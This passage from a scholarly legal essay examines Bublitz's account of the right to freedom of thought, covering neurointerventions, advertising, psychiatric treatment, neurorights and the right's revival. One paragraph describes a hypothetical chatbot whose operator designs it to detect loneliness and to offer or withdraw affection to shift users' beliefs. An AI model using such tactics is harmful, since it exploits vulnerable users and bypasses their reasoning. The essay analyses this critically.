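Covert neurointerventions are the clearest violations. If an interrogator secretly gives a suspect a drug that weakens attention, the suspect cannot resist or even notice the influence, and the interrogator has no right of expression to rely on. Good intentions do not justify such interventions on competent adults. Bublitz discusses an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of one brain region removed people's tendency to give good news more weight than bad. He concludes that using this stimulation on competent adults without their consent would violate Article 18, even though it might make them more rational.

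Targeted advertising is harder to judge. Showing a runner an advertisement for running shoes gives them relevant information. Repeating a message, however, makes people more inclined to believe it without giving them any evidence. Bublitz says that an advertiser who relies on this effect fails to respect people as rational believers, and that the practice is an interference if its effects are severe enough. An advertiser who used personal data to reach gamblers when they were most distressed would exploit a weakness more plainly. The advertiser could still invoke freedom of expression, though Bublitz doubts that selling a product is usually important enough to justify a severe effect.

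A persuasive chatbot could pass or fail this test. It passes if it gives accurate evidence and answers the user's objections, even when the user ends up with a new political opinion. A compelling argument leaves the listener little choice, but the listener still reaches the conclusion by reasoning. The chatbot fails if its operator designs it to detect loneliness and to offer or withdraw affection according to what the user believes. The need for company then takes the place of evidence, as the need for release did in Kang's prison. An "AI" label would only partly satisfy the awareness criterion, because knowing that the chatbot is a machine does not reveal this tactic.

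Human rights law does not bind the chatbot's operator or the advertiser directly, so a complaint would have to be against the state for failing to protect the user. Bublitz's warning that many online practices fall short of a human rights violation applies here too. He thinks exaggerated claims weaken the human rights framework, which can cover only substantial and sufficiently clear cases. Legislators can still set stricter limits than Article 18 requires. This caution is sensible, but much then depends on the word "severe", which the 2021 test does not define.

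### Four hard cases

Critics of the absolute ban cite practices that most people accept but that seem to interfere with thought. Bublitz answered these critics on 4 March 2026 in *Defending the Absolute Nature of Freedom of Thought*, a lecture hosted by the York Centre for Public Policy and Law. Nasseri, in her account of the lecture, lists four counterexamples: psychiatric treatment, witness testimony, the education of children and mental intervention in self-defence.

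Compulsory treatment of psychosis is the most pressing case in practice. Doctors give antipsychotic drugs partly to change delusional beliefs, so a broad and absolute right would forbid it. The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018). Doctors had forcibly medicated a woman with acute psychosis and pressed her to take a critical view of her illness and of her meditation group. The court found an interference with Article 9 but then asked whether it was justified, a question that should not arise for the inner side of the right. It decided against Lithuania because the pressure on her beliefs had no basis in Lithuanian law. Bublitz suspects that the judges wanted to avoid a precedent that would undermine coercive psychiatry as a whole.

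In 2021 Bublitz proposed an exception to the ban for treating patients who are unable to decide about the treatment themselves. The treatment must aim to relieve a substantial deficit in thinking and serve the patient's best interests. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and no less invasive means may be available. The state may not use the treatment mainly for other purposes or to instil moral or political values. Staff who sedate care-home residents to make them easier to handle would therefore violate the right.

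This exception does involve weighing, but mainly of the patient's own gains and losses. The exception would also change current practice. Ligthart and colleagues observe that psychiatrists sometimes treat people who are able to decide and have validly refused, and the exception does not cover them. In the lecture, Bublitz said instead that treatment for severe psychosis may restore the conditions for free thinking and may then fall outside the absolute core of the right.

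Critics object that courts compel witnesses to remember and to disclose what they remember. In 2021 Bublitz was willing to call this an exception. In 2026 he relied instead on general principles of law, such as the duty to testify, which operate in the background of every right. Testifying involves remembering, but the court does not reach into the witness's mind. This is a good answer to the charge that the law imposes a duty to think, but it is less convincing on forced disclosure, because a witness who has never spoken about a crime must still reveal an unexpressed memory. Bublitz needs to explain why a judge may demand that memory under threat of a fine while the police may not scan for it. His best available explanation is that the witness keeps control over what to say.

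Compulsory schooling meets most of Bublitz's criteria for an interference. Children must attend, teachers have power over them, and they get better grades for thinking as the school wants. He replies that children are not yet rational believers and that schooling gives them the knowledge and skills that free thought requires. This justifies teaching arithmetic or how to assess evidence, but it is a much weaker justification for lessons in patriotism or religion, because his exception requires schooling to be neutral about values. Few school systems are fully neutral, so he has to accept either that many of them partly violate the right or that the neutrality condition is too strict.

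Self-defence is so far a hypothetical case, in which a victim could stop an attacker only with a device that suppressed the intention to kill. The law would let the victim injure or even kill the attacker, so it seems odd to forbid a milder intervention in the attacker's mind. Bublitz's appeal to general principles also fits here, since self-defence limits many rights that seem unconditional as written. But if a general principle can permit someone to alter an attacker's mind by force, a government may ask why preventing a terrorist attack should not count as such a principle too.

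### From doubt to a defence of absoluteness

In 2015 Bublitz treated it as an open question whether the strict ban could survive pressing public interests. He was more doubtful in his 2021 chapter, which includes the defined exception and describes the courts' reluctance to use so strong a right as the "tragedy of absolute rights", an idea he credits to his 2014 article. He considered softening the protection, or leaving minor cases to a right to mental integrity that allows exceptions.

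Bublitz later proposed that an interference would violate the right only if it reached a certain intensity or gravity, a threshold Ligthart quotes in his 2025 reply. Courts would consider the importance of the thought, the nature of the interference and the intrusiveness of the means. In an interview that year, Bublitz called for "non-negotiable red lines" against altering or revealing thoughts without consent, even if those lines hampered the police. Yet he also allowed exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with calling the lines non-negotiable.

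In his 2026 lecture, Bublitz defended the right's absoluteness outright. He borrowed the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule without settling all its details. Bublitz argued that later interpreters should keep the absoluteness the drafters agreed on and work out the rest. In practice, his position has changed less than the lecture's title suggests. He still considers treatment and testimony permissible, but he now places them outside the protected core, whereas in 2021 he called them exceptions. The difference could still matter in court, because a government that relies on an exception would normally have to show that it meets the conditions, while a complainant has to show that the right applies.

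Ligthart welcomes the threshold and compares it with the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 of the European Convention. That ban is absolute, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. Judges assess severity from all the circumstances, including the victim's age and health and the effects of the treatment. In *Freedom of thought*, Ligthart and van de Pol (2025) suggest three corresponding factors for assessing mental interference: its mental effects and the method used, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. The comparison also suggests how the right could permit some psychiatric treatment, because medically necessary treatment does not in principle violate Article 3.

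But Ligthart does not think the right is, or should be, completely absolute. In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), he proposes a small number of implied limitations to some of its elements, provided they leave the right's essence intact. This concedes more than a severity threshold does, because a threshold depends on how badly an interference affects the victim, while a limitation lets the state argue that it had good enough reasons to interfere. McCarthy-Jones goes further and can imagine a judge issuing a warrant to search someone's mind.

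Ligthart and colleagues, including Bublitz, observe that the main ways of justifying rights in moral philosophy tend not to support an absolute ban, but rights that people may infringe at least to prevent a catastrophe. Bublitz's best reply is that a state can usually control what people do by physical means, including imprisonment, so it rarely needs to control what they think. Invented emergencies in which altering minds is the only remedy are a poor basis for ordinary law. His reply is persuasive for crime prevention, where the police have other tools, but it does not help with psychosis, where the disordered thinking is itself the problem.

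According to Nasseri, Hengameh Saberi, a professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto who commented on the 2026 lecture, largely agreed with Bublitz's reading of the law but doubted that calling a right absolute ensures its protection. Courts often face several fundamental principles at once, and the formal rank of a norm may not decide the outcome. *Mockutė* supports her doubt, since the judges examined possible justifications for an interference with a woman's beliefs without explaining why it could be justified at all. A severity threshold carries a similar risk, because a court that wants to permit an interference can find that it was not severe enough.

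## Influence on later scholarship and on the debate over neurorights

Later writers cite three of Bublitz's early works for different purposes. "My Mind Is Mine!?", a 2013 book chapter, deals with cognitive liberty. "Crimes against Minds", a 2014 article with Merkel, proposes a right to mental self-determination. Only "Freedom of Thought in the Age of Neuroscience" focuses on the existing right to freedom of thought. A scholar who cites Bublitz may therefore be using his ideas about the mind without accepting, or even mentioning, his call to revive Article 18.

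### Who cited which work

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno made one of the best-known proposals for new rights of the mind. Of Bublitz's work, they cite only the 2013 chapter, from which they take their definition of cognitive liberty. In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), the barrister Susie Alegre argued that no new right is necessary and that lawyers should develop freedom of thought. Her examples of earlier work on the topic are "Crimes against Minds" and a 2012 speech by the American law professor Eben Moglen. Although Bublitz shares her position, she cites him and Merkel as writers who want a new human rights framework.

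In 2019, McCarthy-Jones made much more use of Bublitz's 2014 article on freedom of thought. He took from it a thought experiment in which the authorities watch people in banks, airports and parks for outward signs of particular mental states, creating "zones of restricted freedom of thought". He also adopted its claim that rational argument cannot violate the right, because the free exchange of ideas is the purpose of the right, and its warning that marketing often tries to bypass rational self-control. On the shortage of Strasbourg cases, however, he quoted a chapter Bublitz published in 2011, so Bublitz had made that point before the 2014 article.

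In his 2021 UN report, Shaheed cited the 2014 article once, on the minor point that freedom of opinion depends on freedom of thought. He relied more on a written submission from Bublitz, which he cited five times. He cited it once for the remark that freedom of thought is "the only human right without any real application", and Bublitz credits almost the same words to his 2014 article. Ligthart and colleagues cited the 2014 article in 2022 on the need to clarify the right's scope.

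These five works are a small sample, but they suggest that the article had a modest direct influence. Its diagnosis reached the United Nations mainly because Bublitz kept repeating it.

### Cognitive liberty and freedom of thought

In *On Neurorights*, Ienca (2021) traces the idea of cognitive liberty to Boire and Sententia. Sententia defined it as a person's right to control their own mind, including the electrochemical processes behind their thinking. She saw it as an update of freedom of thought for a time when others can monitor and manipulate the brain. Like Boire, she mainly wanted to protect the individual against the state.

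In the 2013 chapter, Bublitz tied cognitive liberty to a person's freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology. According to Ienca and Andorno, he distinguished three dimensions of cognitive liberty: the freedom to change one's own mind by means one chooses, protection against other people's interventions, and a duty to promote cognitive liberty.

Cognitive liberty and freedom of thought both include a right to refuse. If the police want to stimulate a suspect's brain to make him talkative, he can object on either ground. The two differ when a person wants to take psilocybin to change her outlook. Cognitive liberty supports her, and some of those who wrote to Shaheed argued that arbitrary drug bans amount to state censorship of certain thoughts. Article 18 supports her much less, since Bublitz himself accepts that a claim to tools for thinking cannot be absolute.

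Cognitive liberty covers mental states in general, including moods, which Bublitz leaves outside freedom of thought. It also remains a proposal, whereas Article 18 of the Covenant already binds states. But Bublitz has not always distinguished the two. His chapter for the *Handbook of Neuroethics* is titled "Cognitive Liberty or the International Human Right to Freedom of Thought", which can be read as two names for one right.

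### New rights or a developed old one

Neurorights are rights proposed specifically to protect the brain and mind. Ienca dates the word to April 2017, when he and Andorno used it in a companion piece to their paper. *A new category of human rights*, a post on the blog of the paper's publisher, BioMed Central, presented their four rights under that name.

The first of Ienca and Andorno's four rights is cognitive liberty, which they limit to the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects information in a person's mind from unauthorised collection, storage, use or deletion, even before the person has expressed it. Mental integrity is already in the EU's Charter, but they would extend it to cover harmful, unauthorised intrusions through neurotechnology. Psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habitual preferences from alteration without consent,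 even if no harm results.

They argue by analogy with genetics. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information, which they count as an entirely new right arising from genetics. They expect brain science to require similar additions. But they note that lawyers also adapted the existing rights to privacy and non-discrimination to genetics, so the precedent supports Bublitz's approach too.

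The best argument for new rights is that freedom of thought leaves gaps. Suppose someone tampers with a Parkinson's patient's implanted brain stimulator and makes him more irritable, without changing his beliefs or his ability to reason. This falls outside Article 18 on Bublitz's account, because irritability is an emotion, but a right to psychological continuity would cover it.

Defenders of existing rights can reply that Article 18 is not the only right that protects the mind. The Strasbourg court already protects mental health and personal identity under the right to private life, and Ienca and Andorno call psychological continuity a special case of the right to identity. Ienca and Andorno answer that existing personality rights protect people when they turn mental states into action, but do not protect the underlying brain processes. This is not convincing for Europe, because damage to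 a person's mental health can violate the right to private life whether or not the person acts on it. The tampering case therefore shows only that freedom of thought, not human rights law as a whole, is too narrow to protect the whole mind.

Critics also object to "rights inflation", the habit of calling everything desirable a human right until the label loses its force. Ienca and Andorno take this objection seriously and adopt tests for new rights, including the international lawyer Philip Alston's requirement that a new right not merely repeat existing law. They think cognitive liberty passes because it underlies all other liberties and so cannot be reduced to any existing right.

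Even if a liberty underlies all the others, it can already have a right of its own. In 1937 the US Supreme Court justice Benjamin Cardozo called freedom of thought "the matrix, the indispensable condition" of nearly every other freedom, a passage that Ienca quotes. Cassin said much the same of Article 18. Ienca also says that cognitive liberty protects thoughts before anyone expresses them, but so does the inner side of freedom of thought.

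Bublitz himself made the charge of rights inflation in a 2022 article, "Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance", which rejects the proposals of the Neurorights Initiative, a campaign based at Columbia University. In 2023 the legal scholar Nora Hertz argued in *Neuroethics* that an evolving interpretation of freedom of thought is more convincing than a new right to mental self-determination. Bublitz and Merkel had proposed that right in 2014, so both sides of the debate drew on Bublitz's early work.

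New rights could also be weaker than freedom of thought. Ienca and Andorno leave open whether the right to psychological continuity should be absolute, and mention that a state might be allowed to alter the personalities of persistent violent offenders, though they urge extreme caution. If the alteration affected how the offenders think, Article 18 as Bublitz reads it would forbid it, but a government could cite the newer, more specific right as permission.

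However, a weaker right may be easier for courts to use, and supporters of neurorights can cite Chile as an example. Later in 2017, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and 24 colleagues called in *Nature* for treaty clauses on neurorights. Ienca says their campaign greatly influenced law reform in Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, the Chilean Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator through a consumer headset.

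The court relied on mental integrity and privacy, not freedom of thought. Bublitz could answer that Chile's constitution protected both before the amendment, so the senator might have won without it. Still, the amendment gave the judges a text about brain data, and interpreters of Article 18 have nothing as specific to rely on.

Ligthart and colleagues, including Bublitz, suggest developing freedom of thought together with the existing right to mental integrity. Mental integrity would cover a wide range of mental states and allow exceptions, while freedom of thought would give absolute protection against the more serious interferences. Courts could decide which right applies by asking how significant the mental state is, whether the person could have avoided the interference, and how much and for how long it changed them. This proposal seems the best answer to the gap argument, because it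 covers the patient with the stimulator without a new treaty and without stretching "thought" to include irritability.

### The revival from 2019 to 2025

McCarthy-Jones argued that the purpose of the right was to protect mental autonomy. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, he said the law should above all protect people's ability to control their attention and their deliberate thought. He also wanted absolute protection for internet searches and diaries, arguing that people now think with them. As evidence that surveillance changes this kind of thinking, he cited a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that searches for terms that might get a person into trouble with the government fell by about 10% after Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance in June 2013.

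Absolute protection for internet searches would prevent police from ever examining a murder suspect's search history, even with a warrant. Shaheed noted that extending freedom of thought in this way would cause complications in the justice system, and that privacy law already gives such records qualified protection.

For his 2021 report, Shaheed held consultations in every region and received submissions from 35 civil society groups, 14 individuals and 12 states, among others. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, listed both Shaheed and Bublitz as panellists for an event about the report.

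The report's most useful addition is a division of forbidden influences into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion works by force or threats. Modification changes the brain directly, for instance with drugs, and the victim may not notice it. Manipulation works through a person's psychology, and Shaheed listed four factors for recognising it:

- whether the person consented
- whether the influence was hidden
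- whether the influencer exploited an imbalance of power
- whether it caused harm

Unlike Bublitz's 2021 test, this list does not require a substantial effect. Shaheed noted a dispute over whether harm is necessary, and said that undermining someone's rational decision-making may impair the right even when the result is good for them.

Shaheed did not settle what "thought" means, but he asked the UN human rights system to clarify the right, including through a general comment. He also made practical demands of companies, including that neurotechnology firms should let users delete their brain data and should process raw data on the device where possible.

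Ligthart and colleagues responded the next year with an analysis by lawyers, philosophers and a psychiatrist. They warned against assuming, as Shaheed seemed to, that the absolute right covers all mental privacy. The Strasbourg court usually treats a witness's duty to disclose what they know as a matter of freedom of expression, which allows exceptions. If freedom of thought covered every unexpressed memory, that settled practice would be hard to defend. The correction was useful because advocates of the right had tended to list the things it might protect without asking which other rights already dealt with them.

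Two large collections appeared in 2025. *The Cambridge Handbook of Freedom of Thought*, edited by Patrick O'Callaghan and Bethany Shiner, includes the chapter in which Ligthart and van de Pol set out factors for judging the severity of an interference. The second volume edited by Blitz and Bublitz contains Bublitz's fullest defence of a wide meaning of "thought", together with Ligthart's reply. Ligthart agrees with Bublitz that the right should be central to debates about human rights for the mind, and that a threshold of infringement could keep it from becoming too broad. He expects that one of the main questions in the coming years will be which interferences are serious enough to meet that threshold.

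By 2022, bioethics committees at UNESCO and the Council of Europe were examining whether existing rights were sufficient for neurotechnology. In 2024, an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council drafted a report on neurotechnology and human rights. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

### How much of the revival is due to Bublitz

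Ligthart writes that Bublitz has spent a decade trying to revive the right, "with success". As evidence he cites growing interest among academics and policymakers: the two volumes edited by Blitz and Bublitz, the Cambridge handbook, Shaheed's report and the 2024 draft. These are good evidence that people are discussing the right again, but weaker evidence that Bublitz caused the discussion, since he co-edited two of the five and contributed to a third. Ligthart is also a frequent co-author of Bublitz's, but he disagrees with him about the scope of the right and has no obvious reason to flatter him.

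The framework that scholars now use comes only partly from Bublitz. Alegre and McCarthy-Jones both credit the division into forced disclosure, punishment and manipulation to the Dutch lawyer Ben Vermeulen's 2006 commentary on the European Convention. Shaheed's report uses much the same division.

Concern about online data was probably at least as important as concern about brain scanners. Alegre wrote mainly about the internet and big data, and worried that companies could infer people's moods and personalities from what they "like" on Facebook. McCarthy-Jones discussed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political advertising. Shaheed's section on technology has eight paragraphs on data-driven inference and targeted messages, and four on neurotechnology. He cited experiments in the United States and India in which changing the order of search results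 shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

Bublitz had already discussed marketing in 2014, but he has since warned against treating most online practices as human rights violations. Much of the new interest in the right to freedom of thought comes from people who want to treat them that way, so the revival has gone partly in a direction he did not choose.

The right to freedom of thought has had little effect in court. Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee had twice declined to consider it after finding a violation of freedom of expression. He also cited *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999) as an example of the European Court of Human Rights avoiding the right. In that case the Catalan authorities had handed suspected sect members over to their families, who kept them in a hotel for "deprogramming". The judges found a violation of the right to liberty and did not examine the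 complaint about freedom of thought and religion, even though the purpose of holding the captives was to change their beliefs.

In his 2025 reply, Ligthart still knew of no Strasbourg ruling that dealt substantively with the internal freedom of thought. Spain's Constitutional Court has come closer to addressing the concerns behind the revival. In 2019 it ruled that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor messages to individual voters, threatened "ideological freedom", which scholars interpret as a mixture of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion. But the case concerned data about people's political opinions rather than data about their brains, and the judges applied Spain's constitution.
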